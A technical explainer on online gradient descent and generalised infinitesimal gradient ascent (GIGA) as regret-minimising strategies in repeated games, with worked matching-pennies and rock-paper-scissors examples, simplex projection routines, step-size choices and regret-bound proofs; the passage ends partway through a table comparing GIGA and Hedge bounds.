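# Online gradient descent and generalised infinitesimal gradient ascent (GIGA) as regret-minimising methods in repeated games

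## Repeated games, mixed strategies and regret

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced generalised infinitesimal gradient ascent (GIGA), a method for playing a game repeatedly against opponents about whom the player knows nothing in advance. After each round, the player looks at what each action would have earned and shifts some probability towards the better ones. GIGA is a special case of online gradient descent, a general method for making repeated choices when the loss from each is revealed only afterwards. GIGA's main attraction is that its regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponents do. Regret is the total that the best single action would have earned over all the rounds minus the total that the player earned.

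### The setting

In matching pennies, a learner and an opponent each lay down a coin. The learner wins 1 from the opponent if the coins show the same face and loses 1 to the opponent if they differ. If the learner always lays heads, an observant opponent will always lay tails, so the learner does better to leave the choice partly to chance.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions, written as a vector x with one entry per action. In matching pennies, (0.5, 0.5) means playing heads and tails with equal probability, and (0.75, 0.25) means playing heads with probability 0.75. The simplex is the set of all such vectors, whose entries are at least 0 and sum to 1. With two actions, it is a line segment, which in matching pennies goes from "always heads" to "always tails". With three, as in rock-paper-scissors, it is a triangle with one pure action at each corner.

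In each round t, the learner commits to a mixed strategy x_t, the opponents make their moves, and the learner then sees the payoff vector r_t, which lists what each of its actions would have earned. In matching pennies, for example, if the learner wins by matching and the opponent plays heads, the payoff vector is (1, −1), whichever side the learner played. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, let the opponent choose after the learner has fixed its probabilities, so the opponent may know those probabilities but not which action will be drawn. The learner doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs or plans. Payoffs must stay within fixed bounds because, as Hazan (2019) explains in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, an adversary free to choose the scale could make the first loss so large, and all later losses so small, that the learner could never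 recover.

The player's expected payoff in round t is the inner product r_t · x_t, that is, each action's payoff times its probability, added up. Against heads, the strategy (0.75, 0.25) earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. This quantity is linear in the strategy. Adding a little to the weight on action a raises it by that amount times r_t(a), wherever in the simplex the player stands. So the gradient of the expected payoff, the direction in which it rises fastest, is the payoff vector itself, and the player has nothing to differentiate. (Much of the literature works with losses or costs. A cost is a payoff with its sign reversed, and gradient descent on costs is the same thing as gradient ascent on payoffs.)

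### Regret

Written out, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over actions a of [r_1(a) + … + r_T(a)] − [r_1 · x_1 + … + r_T · x_T].

Regret is measured against the best single action played in every round. Allowing fixed mixtures would not raise this benchmark, because the total payoff of a fixed mixture is a weighted average of the single actions' totals and cannot exceed the largest of them.

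Suppose the opponent in matching pennies plays heads, heads, tails, heads. The learner starts with probability 0.5 on each face and, after each round, moves 0.25 of probability to the face that would have won.

| Round | Opponent | Payoff vector (heads, tails) | Learner's strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 2 | heads | (1, −1) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 |
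| 3 | tails | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | heads | (1, −1) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 |

The learner's total is 0. Always playing heads would have earned 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and always playing tails −2, so the regret is 2 − 0 = 2. The regret comes entirely from the three rounds in which the learner hedged. Round 3, the learner's worst, adds nothing because always playing heads lost that round too.

Regret can also be negative. A player who guessed right in all four rounds would have earned 4, and its regret would be −2. The standard definition therefore calls a method no-regret if its regret per round, R_T / T, is at most zero in the limit against every opponent (Bowling, 2005, *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning*). Total regret can keep growing forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. GIGA's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number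 of rounds. If regret were 2 after 4 rounds and grew at this rate, it would be 20 after 400 rounds, and regret per round would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

Regret compares the player with a single fixed action, rather than the best sequence of actions, because no method can guarantee a loss close to that of the best sequence. Blum and Mansour prove this using losses of 0 and 1 over N actions. In each round the adversary assigns a loss of 0 to the action the learner is least likely to play and a loss of 1 to all the others. The least likely action has probability at most 1/N, so the learner's expected loss is at least 1 − 1/N per round, while the best sequence in hindsight has no loss.

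### Following the best action so far

The obvious way to compete with the best single action is to play, in each round, the action with the highest total so far. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls this rule follow-the-leader. An opponent who anticipates it can win every round of matching pennies. If the learner breaks ties in favour of heads, it plays heads in round 1 and the opponent plays tails. Tails now leads by 1 to −1, so the learner plays tails and the opponent plays heads. Both totals return to zero, and the cycle repeats. After T rounds the learner has lost T points. Always playing heads would have broken even over any even number of rounds, so for even T the regret is T, and the average regret stays at one point per round.

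Every deterministic rule, meaning any rule that picks a single action with certainty in each round, has the same problem. Blum and Mansour let the opponent assign a loss of 1 to the action the rule is about to pick and 0 to the rest, so the rule loses T over T rounds. With N actions to choose from, the rule must have picked some action at most T/N times, and playing that action throughout would have lost only in those rounds. Following the leader loses at most N − 1 more than N times the best action's loss, which is a respectable guarantee if some action hardly ever loses. But if even the best action loses regularly, the bound allows regret proportional to T.

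Following the leader can fail even when the opponent does not adapt to the player. In an example from Orabona, the player picks a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number multiplied by a slope. The slopes are fixed in advance: −0.5 in the first round, then alternately 1 and −1. The running total of the slopes therefore alternates between −0.5 and 0.5, and the leader is always the extreme that is about to do worst. The player loses 1 in every round after the first, whereas choosing 0 throughout would have given no loss.

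Follow-the-leader goes wrong because the leader, the best strategy to date, can change abruptly. Totals are linear in the strategy, so the leader sits at a corner of the simplex (ties aside), and a small change in the totals can move it to another corner. The same rule does very well when the leader moves slowly. In Orabona's example, a player guesses numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The leader is then the average of the numbers seen so far, which round t can shift by only about 1/t, and the regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T.

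Tossing a coin when the totals are level helps, but not enough. In matching pennies, the learner would break even in the level rounds, then play whichever face was ahead with certainty and lose, so its regret would still be half a point per round. Blum and Mansour conclude that actions close behind the leader also need some weight, so that an action's probability declines gradually as it falls further behind. GIGA is gradual in a different sense, since each new strategy is only a short step from the last.

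### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has each player choose heads and tails with probability 0.5. Both faces then earn 0 on average, so neither player can improve. If either player uses an uneven mixture, the other earns more on average from one face than from the other.

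A player can follow an equilibrium strategy and still have high regret. Against an opponent who lays heads three times in four, the equilibrium strategy earns an average of 0 per round while "always heads" earns 0.5, so the equilibrium player's regret grows by about 0.5 per round. Bowling criticises learners designed to find equilibria because they can miss the best reply even to an opponent who never adapts. In *No-regret Algorithms for Online Convex Programs*, Gordon tested a no-regret method related to GIGA in one-card poker, a game with a 13-card deck and one small round of betting. The method played the dealer against a gambler with a fixed policy. The dealer soon learned to win by exploiting the gambler's weaknesses, and never settled on the strategy that is safest against a perfect opponent.

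### Where the method came from

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging an action by how far it falls short of the best action in the same circumstances. Savage disliked the word "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion"; John Milnor appears to have suggested it in the same year. In 1957 James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, applied this comparison to repeated games and gave a randomised method whose average regret tends to zero.

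Hannan's method is close to following the leader. As Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) describe it in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, the player makes a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves, and the smoothing removes the abrupt jumps. Few people noticed Hannan's results, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest that his cryptic style and notation were partly to blame. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered the results only in the 1990s. As a result, much the same property has several names. The game theorists Hart and Mas-Colell speak of Hannan-consistent strategies. *Conditional Universal Consistency*, which credits David Blackwell (1956) alongside Hannan with the first such rules, uses "universal consistency", as does Zinkevich's paper.

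Gradient methods for repeated games developed separately. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) studies two players with two actions each, so that a strategy is a single number, the probability of the first action. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. In matching pennies, suppose the learner wins when the coins match and the opponent plays heads with probability β. Heads then earns the learner 2β − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2β. The slope is the difference, 4β − 2, so the learner moves towards heads whenever β is above one half. The paper analyses the limit as the step size goes to zero, hence the name infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA). It proves that when both players use IGA, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies never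 converge. The theorem does not cover play against an arbitrary opponent, and it assumes that each player knows the payoff matrices and sees the other's mixed strategy.

Geoffrey Gordon had already used the duality theory of convex functions to derive worst-case regret bounds for a range of learning algorithms in *Regret bounds for prediction problems* (Gordon, 1999). In the later paper with the poker experiment, he notes that the GGD algorithm, published somewhat before Zinkevich's and with a weaker bound, is equivalent at a fixed learning rate to a variant that Zinkevich called "lazy projection".

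Zinkevich combined the gradient method with the regret guarantee by posing a more general problem, online convex programming. The player knows in advance a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. In each step it must pick a point from the set before seeing that step's convex cost function. A farm faces this problem when it must decide what to grow before it learns crop prices. A player in a repeated game also faces it, with the simplex as the convex set and the negative of the expected payoff as the cost. Hazan credits Zinkevich with first defining the model, while Gordon traces the problem to Hannan and credits Zinkevich with the name and the gradient algorithm.

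For games, GIGA improved on IGA because its guarantee covered any opponent and the player could have any number of actions. With two actions, the learner only has to track one probability between 0 and 1, but with more it must adjust a whole vector, and a step along the payoff vector will usually land outside the simplex. As Bowling explains, GIGA takes the step anyway and then projects the result onto the nearest valid strategy.

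## One round of the algorithm: the gradient step and the projection

Before the first round, a player using GIGA chooses a starting strategy x_1, which may be any point of the simplex, and a step size η_t for each round. Round t then has four steps:

1. Draw an action at random with the probabilities in x_t, and play it.
2. Observe the opponents' moves and write down the payoff vector r_t.
3. Take the gradient step, y = x_t + η_t r_t.
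4. Set x_{t+1} to the projection of y, which is the point of the simplex closest to y in ordinary Euclidean distance.

The action drawn in step 1 determines what the player earns, but it has no effect on steps 3 and 4. The update uses the whole payoff vector, so, as Bowling points out, the player must know the game and see what the opponent did. (A player who sees only the payoff of its own action has to estimate the other entries.)

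The learner in the matching pennies table, who moved 0.25 of probability to the winning face after each round, was already following this procedure with a step size of 0.25. There the projection had no work to do, because every step landed on a valid strategy. With more actions or longer steps, that stops being true. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors holds the strategy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), listed in the order of the game's name, and uses a step size of 1, which is far too large for good play but keeps the arithmetic simple. The opponent plays paper. Rock would have lost, paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the payoff vector is (−1, 0, 1) and

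y = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) + (−1, 0, 1) = (−0.5, 0.3, 1.2).

The entries sum to 1, but nobody can play rock with probability −0.5.

### Deriving the projection

Write x(a) for the probability of action a. The projection is the x in the simplex that minimises

½ [(x(1) − y(1))² + … + (x(n) − y(n))²].

To find the minimiser x, we can consider the effect of moving a tiny amount ε of probability from action a to action b. To first order, this changes the objective by ε[(y(a) − x(a)) − (y(b) − x(b))]. If x is the minimiser, no such move can lower the objective, and two facts follow.

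If actions a and b both have positive probability, probability can move in either direction between them, so the bracket must be zero. The gap y − x is therefore the same for every action with positive probability. We call this common gap τ.

Suppose action b has probability zero. Probability can move to b but not away from it, so the bracket need only be at least zero. Since x(b) = 0, this means τ − y(b) ≥ 0, or y(b) ≤ τ.

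Together these conditions give the whole solution:

x(a) = max(y(a) − τ, 0) for every action a.

The player subtracts one threshold, τ, from every entry and sets the negative results to zero. The objective is strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser, and the optimality conditions suffice to identify it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013) derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers in *Projection onto the probability simplex*. Their λ, the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, equals −τ.

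The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 also fixes the threshold τ. As τ rises from very low values, the sum of max(y(a) − τ, 0) falls continuously from arbitrarily large values to zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one τ. *Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing* uses this argument in its proof. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang picture the entries of y as points on a number line, all shifted by the same amount until those to the right of zero sum to 1.

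In the example, τ is 0.25. Subtracting it from (−0.5, 0.3, 1.2) gives (−0.75, 0.05, 0.95), and the new strategy is (0, 0.05, 0.95).

### Finding the threshold

If the player knows which actions survive, they can find τ by adding up the survivors' entries, subtracting 1, and dividing by the number of survivors, because these entries must sum to 1 after each is reduced by τ. The survivors are always the actions with the largest entries of y, so there are only n possible sets of survivors to check.

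The standard routine sorts the entries from largest to smallest, u_1 ≥ u_2 ≥ … ≥ u_n. For each j it computes the threshold that would be right if exactly the top j survived,

τ_j = (u_1 + … + u_j − 1) / j,

and it takes the largest j for which u_j is still above τ_j. The table works through the example.

| j | u_j | Sum of the top j | τ_j | Is u_j above τ_j? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (scissors) | 1.2 | 0.2 | yes |
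| 2 | 0.3 (paper) | 1.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 (rock) | 1.0 | 0 | no |

The largest j that passes is 2, so τ = τ_2 = 0.25.

The routine works because each candidate is a weighted average of its predecessor and the next entry: τ_{j+1} = (j τ_j + u_{j+1}) / (j + 1). If the next entry is above τ_j, it raises the average but stays above it, so it passes its own test. Once an entry fails, the average does not rise and stays at or above that entry. No later entry is larger, so all the later tests fail too. The candidates therefore rise until the correct one and never exceed it afterwards, so τ is the largest of the τ_j, which gives a one-line check on any implementation.

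Sorting dominates the running time, which is therefore proportional to n log n for n actions. Many people cite *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) for the routine, but Duchi and colleagues say that several authors rediscovered the idea, and they trace it to work by Gafni and Bertsekas in 1984.

They also give a method that avoids the sort. It picks a random entry as a trial threshold and adds up the amounts by which larger entries exceed it. If the total is below 1, the true threshold is lower, so the trial entry and everything above it stay positive. If the total is 1 or more, the trial entry and everything below it become zero. Repeating this on the undecided entries takes time proportional to n on average. For steps that change only k entries, a version that stores the strategy in a balanced search tree takes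 time proportional to k log n.

Later methods are faster. *Fast Projection onto the Simplex and the l1 Ball* (2014) introduced a faster exact method and constructed inputs on which Michelot's older method takes time proportional to n². In *A filtered bucket-clustering method for projection onto the simplex*, Perez, Barlaud and colleagues (2019) sort the entries only roughly, into buckets, and discard along the way entries that will be zero in the projection, so their method takes time proportional to n even in the worst case.

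Faster projection methods don't matter for most games. In tests for *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* (2026), running the projection on several processor cores brought no significant gain for vectors of up to about 10,000 entries. The plain sort-and-threshold routine is still used on graphics processors. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) speeds it up by fusing its stages into one program, because for blocks of a few hundred to a few thousand entries the processor spends more time launching the separate stages and moving data between them than on the arithmetic.

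### Shifted payoffs and zero probabilities

Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the update. It raises every entry of y by the same amount c, which raises the threshold τ by c and leaves the differences y(a) − τ unchanged. Payoffs of (9, 10, 11) therefore move the player the same way as (−1, 0, 1). Regret is also unchanged, because the constant raises the player's total and every action's total equally. The constant can differ from round to round, so a player can subtract any baseline from the payoffs, such as its expected payoff in that round. Multiplying the payoffs by a constant does change the update, because it has the same effect as changing the step size.

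If the player first subtracts the average payoff from each action's payoff, the gradient step keeps the sum of the entries at 1, and the projection changes nothing unless an entry is negative. With two actions, GIGA then only needs to update the probability of the first action. The player adds half the step size times the first action's payoff minus the second's, and cuts the result off at 0 or 1. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the step that IGA takes.

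The projection can also set a probability to exactly zero, as it did with rock. An action at zero gets positive probability again as soon as its payoff, multiplied by the step size, exceeds that round's threshold. Methods such as the exponentiated-gradient algorithm instead multiply each probability by a positive factor that depends on the payoff, so a positive probability never reaches zero, and a probability that starts at zero stays there.

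### Greedy and lazy projection

In GIGA, each gradient step starts from the strategy the player has just used. Zinkevich called this greedy projection, and he also described a lazy version. The lazy player keeps a running total u, which starts at x_1, and adds η r_t to it after every round. The player uses the projection of u as its strategy but never replaces u with that projection.

The two versions agree as long as every action keeps a positive probability, because each projection then shifts all the entries by the same amount, which has no effect on later projections. They can differ once an action's probability reaches zero. The next table continues the rock-paper-scissors example, with the opponent playing rock in the second round and scissors in the third.

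| Round | Opponent | Payoff vector | Greedy: y | Greedy: next strategy | Lazy: running total | Lazy: next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper | (−1, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.3, 1.2) | (0, 0.05, 0.95) | (−0.5, 0.3, 1.2) | (0, 0.05, 0.95) |
| 2 | rock | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1.05, −0.05) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 1.3, 0.2) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | scissors | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |

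The opponent has played each move once, so each of the player's actions has a total payoff of zero. The lazy player is back at its starting strategy, but the greedy player now plays rock with probability 1, because the projection in round 1 raised rock from −0.5 to 0 and so erased half a point of its losses. The greedy result also depends on the order of the moves. If the opponent had played scissors, rock and paper in that order, the greedy player would have finished at (0, 0.25, 0.75) and the lazy player again at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

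Lazy projection is a form of follow-the-regularised-leader, which repairs follow-the-leader by subtracting a penalty from each strategy's total payoff to prevent the leader's sudden jumps between corners. With a squared-distance penalty, it plays the x in the simplex that maximises

x · (r_1 + … + r_t) − (1/2η) ‖x − x_1‖²,

where ‖x − x_1‖ is the ordinary distance between x and the starting strategy. To see that this is lazy projection, multiply the expression by η, which does not change the maximiser, and complete the square. The result is

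−½ ‖x − u‖², with u = x_1 + η (r_1 + … + r_t),

plus terms that do not involve x. Maximising it means finding the point of the simplex closest to u, and u is the lazy player's running total. The argument is short enough that the University of Washington's *Theoretical Homework Exercise 2* (2014) leaves the equivalence for students to prove. The formula also shows what the step size does here: as η grows the penalty fades, and the player is back to following the leader.

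The same algebra shows that greedy projection solves a similar problem, maximising x · r_t − (1/2η_t) ‖x − x_t‖². This objective includes only the latest payoffs and penalises distance from the latest strategy, so the player has to store only that strategy. McMahan (2014), in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning*, notes the same feature in the wider family of mirror descent methods.

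*Partially Lazy Gradient Descent for Smoothed Online Learning* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2026) compares the greedy and lazy versions. With a constant step size, both have regret that grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and neither can move further in one round than the step size times the length of the payoff vector. In practice the lazy player often moves much less. Once it reaches a corner, it stays there unless new payoffs change which strategy is best on the accumulated record, while the greedy player keeps responding to the latest payoffs.

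That steadiness is a disadvantage when the best action changes. Suppose a learner plays matching pennies with a step size of 0.25, starting at (0.5, 0.5), against an opponent who plays heads for 100 rounds and then tails for 100. Both versions reach "always heads" after two rounds. When the opponent switches, the greedy learner needs four rounds to reach "always tails", and it finishes with a total payoff of 193.5. The lazy learner's running total still strongly favours heads after the first 100 rounds, so it plays heads with certainty for the next 99 rounds, loses them all, and finishes with −1. Its regret is still only 1, because playing either face throughout would have earned 0.

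Mhaisen and Iosifidis measure performance against a benchmark that may change over time, and cite a proof by Jacobsen and Cutkosky that purely lazy methods can fall behind such a benchmark by an amount proportional to the number of rounds T. Their own method accumulates payoffs lazily for k rounds, then restarts the total from the player's current strategy. Setting k to 1 gives greedy projection, and setting it to T gives lazy projection. If the benchmark moves a total distance P over the T rounds, k can be as large as a constant times √(T/P) without worsening the order of the regret.

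### Errors in code

The most common shortcut is to set negative entries to zero and divide by the sum instead of projecting. In the example, this turns (−0.5, 0.3, 1.2) into (0, 0.2, 0.8) rather than (0, 0.05, 0.95). The shortcut breaks the constant-shift property. With payoffs of (9, 10, 11) in place of (−1, 0, 1), and an opponent who always plays paper, the strategy settles at about (0.30, 0.33, 0.37). It earns 10.07 per round on average while "always scissors" earns 11, so regret keeps growing by 0.93 per round. If the constant is negative enough, every entry becomes zero and the program divides by zero. Two tests expose this error. Adding a constant to all the payoffs should leave the strategies unchanged, and projecting should preserve the gaps between surviving actions. In the example, the gap is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 before projection. A true projection keeps it at 0.9, but the shortcut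 reduces it to 0.6.

Sign errors can occur in both the gradient step and the projection threshold. Code written for losses subtracts the gradient, so a player who gives it payoffs will learn the worst action. In the example, the first step would lead to (1, 0, 0), which always plays rock, against an opponent who has just played paper. A fixed opponent makes a good test, since the strategy should move to the best reply and stay there. For the threshold, Duchi and colleagues subtract theirs, while Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang add λ. A program that mixes the two conventions adds 0.25 in the example and returns (0, 0.55, 1.45), which sums to 2 instead of 1.

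The gradient of the expected payoff is the payoff vector alone, so the update does not multiply each payoff by its probability, as the expected payoff does. Weighting the payoffs by the strategy would give (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) after the first round of the example, and paper would gain probability when it should lose most of it.

In lazy projection, overwriting the running total with the projected strategy turns the method into greedy projection without any error message. The three-round example distinguishes the two. A subtler error occurs when the step size changes over time. Suppose the lazy learner in matching pennies adds η_t r_t to its total, with the common choice η_t = 1/√t. Early payoffs then count for more than late ones, so after 100 rounds of heads the learner would go on playing heads with certainty through 264 rounds of tails. Its regret after those 364 rounds would be 329. *A Unified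 View of Regularized Dual Averaging and Mirror Descent* (2010) explains that the total can get stuck so far outside the feasible set that the shrinking steps cannot bring it back. The remedy is to store the plain sum of the payoffs and multiply the whole sum by the current step size before each projection.

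## Setting the step size and proving the regret bound

The earlier examples used step sizes of 0.25 and 1 to keep the arithmetic short, but real play needs a more careful choice. If the step size is too large, GIGA jumps between corners of the simplex as follow-the-leader does, and if it is too small, the strategy hardly leaves its starting point. Each problem adds a term to the regret bound in the proof, and the best step size balances the two terms.

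### The inequality for one round

The benchmark z is any fixed strategy in the simplex. The proof tracks the distance between the player's strategy and z, using the fact that replacing a point y by its projection p onto the simplex never increases the distance to z. The simplex contains the whole segment from p to z. If the angle at p between the directions to y and z were less than a right angle, a short move from p towards z would therefore reach a point of the simplex closer to y, and p would not be the closest point. So the angle is at least a right angle, which makes the opposite side, from y to z, the longest side of the triangle, and |p − z| ≤ |y − z|.

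Now take y = x_t + η_t r_t, whose projection is x_{t+1}, and expand the square:

|x_{t+1} − z|² ≤ |x_t − z|² − 2η_t r_t · (z − x_t) + η_t² |r_t|².

Rearranging gives

r_t · (z − x_t) ≤ (|x_t − z|² − |x_{t+1} − z|²) / (2η_t) + η_t |r_t|² / 2.

The left side is the amount by which z beat the player in round t. If this exceeds η_t |r_t|² / 2, the allowance for overshooting, the player must have moved closer to z. The distance cannot fall below zero, which limits how much closer the player can get. The argument holds however r_t was generated.

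The four rounds of matching pennies in the first section illustrate the inequality. The step size was 0.25, every payoff vector had squared length 2, and the best action was "always heads", so z = (1, 0).

| Round | Squared distance to z, before and after | Distance term | Overshoot term | Amount by which z won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
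| 3 | 0, 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 2, the regret found earlier. The bound holds with equality here because no step left the simplex. When a step does leave the simplex and is projected back, the regret is at or below the bound.

The same proof works for online gradient descent on any convex cost. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the player's excess cost over z is at most the gradient multiplied by x_t − z, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

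### Adding up the rounds

With a fixed step size η, the distance terms cancel in pairs when summed, and only the first and last survive. Dropping the last, which is negative, leaves

R_T ≤ |x_1 − z|² / (2η) + η (|r_1|² + … + |r_T|²) / 2.

Let D be the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between two of its points, and let G be an upper bound on the length of the payoff vectors. The bound is then at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The first term falls as η grows and the second rises. They are equal at

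η = D / (G√T),

which is also where the sum is smallest, and the regret is then at most DG√T. Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, gives this version of the proof and notes that the bound has no explicit dependence on the dimension. In a game, the number of actions enters through G.

Zinkevich's choice was a shrinking step, η_t = 1/√t, which needs no knowledge of T. The distance terms no longer cancel exactly. Write d_t for |x_t − z|². After regrouping, each d_t from the second round on has the coefficient 1/(2η_t) − 1/(2η_{t−1}), which is positive because the steps shrink. Replacing every d_t by its maximum, D², makes the coefficients cancel and leaves D²/(2η_T) = D²√T/2. For the overshoot terms, 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is at most 2√T − 1. Together these give Zinkevich's bound:

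R_T ≤ D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2) G².

The two points of the simplex that are furthest apart are two corners, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so D = √2. If every payoff lies between −r_max and r_max, a payoff vector with n entries has squared length at most n r_max². As Bowling reports it, the bound for GIGA is therefore

R_T ≤ √T + n r_max² (√T − 1/2).

In a game with three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, this bound comes to 100 + 3 × 99.5, or about 399, after 10,000 rounds, which is 0.04 per round. The tuned fixed step is √2/(√3 × 100), about 0.008, and its bound is √2 × √3 × 100, about 245, or 0.025 per round. The bound per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With the tuned step, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 60,000 rounds.

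### Choosing the step in practice

The fixed-step bound grows with the distance from the starting strategy to z, so a player can reduce it by starting at the uniform strategy, whose squared distance to any corner is 1 − 1/n instead of 2. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the tuned step becomes √((1 − 1/n)/(nT)) and the bound becomes √((n − 1)T), which is 141 in the three-action example. A shrinking step gains less from this, because the proof then has to allow for the strategy being far from z later on, when small steps make it slow to return.

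It also helps to subtract a constant from all the payoffs before measuring G. This changes neither the play nor the regret, so the player can choose the constant that makes the payoff vectors shortest. For example, the payoff vector (9, 10, 11) has length 17.4, but subtracting its average gives (−1, 0, 1), which has length 1.4. A player who computed G from the raw payoffs would set the step size about 12 times too small. In rock-paper-scissors, every payoff vector against a pure action has squared length 2 rather than 3, so the 245 above can be lowered to 200.

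The tuned step also requires T. If play carries on past the planned end, a fixed step stops being no-regret, because the overshoot term keeps adding up to ηG²/2 per round. A player who does not know T has several options:

- Use a shrinking step with the right scale. With η_t = D/(G√(2t)), the bound is DG√(2T) at every T, which is only 41% worse than the tuned fixed step. For three actions and 10,000 rounds it is 346, against 399 for the plain 1/√t.
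- Restart with a tuned step in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, the so-called doubling trick. Adding up the blocks gives a bound of about 3.4 DG√T, and the player discards what it has learned at every restart.
- Let the payoffs set the step. AdaGrad-Norm, which Kwon (2025), in *A Regret Minimization Approach to Fixed-Point Iterations*, describes as the simplest member of the AdaGrad family, has a single step size that depends on the data. With η_t = D/√(2(|r_1|² + … + |r_t|²)), the proof above gives a bound of √2 D times the square root of the total squared length of the payoff vectors. This needs neither T nor r_max, and it is smaller when the payoffs turn out to be small.

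The first option is usually better than the second. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) compares shrinking steps, restarts and a fixed step for Hedge, a rival method described below. All three have worst-case regret of the same order, but the shrinking step does better than the others on some easier sequences, without any modification. (Regret matching, which a later section uses, avoids the problem by having no step size at all.)

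### Why the square root stays

In matching pennies, suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin in every round. The learner's expected payoff is 0 whatever it does. The best single face in hindsight earns the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails, which after T tosses averages about √(2T/π), or 0.8√T. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 80 after 10,000 rounds. Because this is an average over coin sequences, every learner has at least that much regret on some sequence. Hazan, Agarwal and Kale (2007), in *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*, give this example with random slopes on the interval from −1 to 1, and point out that the opponent need not be hostile, since a fixed distribution is enough.

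With two actions, a uniform start and the tuned step size of 0.005, GIGA guarantees regret of at most √T = 100 over T = 10,000 rounds. No method can guarantee regret more than about a fifth lower than this.

Hazan and colleagues are better known for showing that regret can grow much more slowly for some costs. They assume that every cost function is H-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as (H/2)|x|². With steps η_t = 1/(Ht), online gradient descent then has regret of at most

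(G²/2H)(1 + ln T).

For G² = 3 and H = 1, this bound is about 15 after 10,000 rounds. The proof uses curvature only through the fact that a strongly convex cost lies above its tangent by at least (H/2)|x_t − z|², which adds a term −(H/2)|x_t − z|² to each round's bound. This term exactly cancels the growth of 1/(2η_t) from one round to the next, so the distance terms vanish. Only the overshoot terms remain, and they add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like ln T.

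A player's expected payoff in a game is linear in its strategy, so H = 0 and the curvature term that did the cancelling vanishes. The coin-tossing opponent shows that no other algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret either. The player could add curvature by subtracting (H/2)|x|² from its payoff in each round, but this penalty distorts the payoff by up to about H/2 per round. Choosing H to balance the distortion against the benefit of curvature gives a regret bound of order √(T ln T), slightly worse than plain GIGA's.

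Borrowing only the step size gives much higher regret. Suppose the learner in matching pennies uses η_t = 1/t, and the opponent switches face after rounds 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each phase is twice as long as all the earlier play, and the learner spends most of it moving to the new face in ever smaller steps. Just before each switch, its regret is about 0.22 per round, however long the game has lasted. After 19,683 rounds its total regret is about 4,300, whereas Zinkevich's step size guarantees at most 420.

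### Hedge and the number of actions

The regret bound's growth with the square root of T is settled, but the factor in front can vary. *Computing Optimal Regularizers for Online Linear Optimization* (2024) explains that the best factor depends on the geometry of the set of strategies and the set of possible losses. For a simplex with payoffs between −1 and 1, another method is better suited than online gradient descent.

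Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, starts from the uniform strategy and multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(η r_t(a)) after every round, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponentiated-gradient update mentioned earlier. Its regret proof is short too. Let Z_t be the total that the player divides by in round t. For payoffs between −1 and 1, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives

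ln Z_t ≤ η r_t · x_t + η²/2.

After T rounds, the probability of action a is (1/n) exp(η × a's total payoff), divided by all the Z_t. A probability cannot exceed 1, so η times a's total payoff is at most ln n plus the sum of the ln Z_t. Substituting the inequality and dividing by η gives

R_T ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2,

and the best step, η = √(2 ln n / T), makes this √(2T ln n). The table sets the bounds side by side for 10,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1.

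| Method and step | Bound | 3 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGA, η_t = 1/√t | √T + n(√T − 1/2) | 399 | 99,600 |
| GIGA, η_t = D/(G√(2t)) | √(4nT) | 346 | 6,325 |
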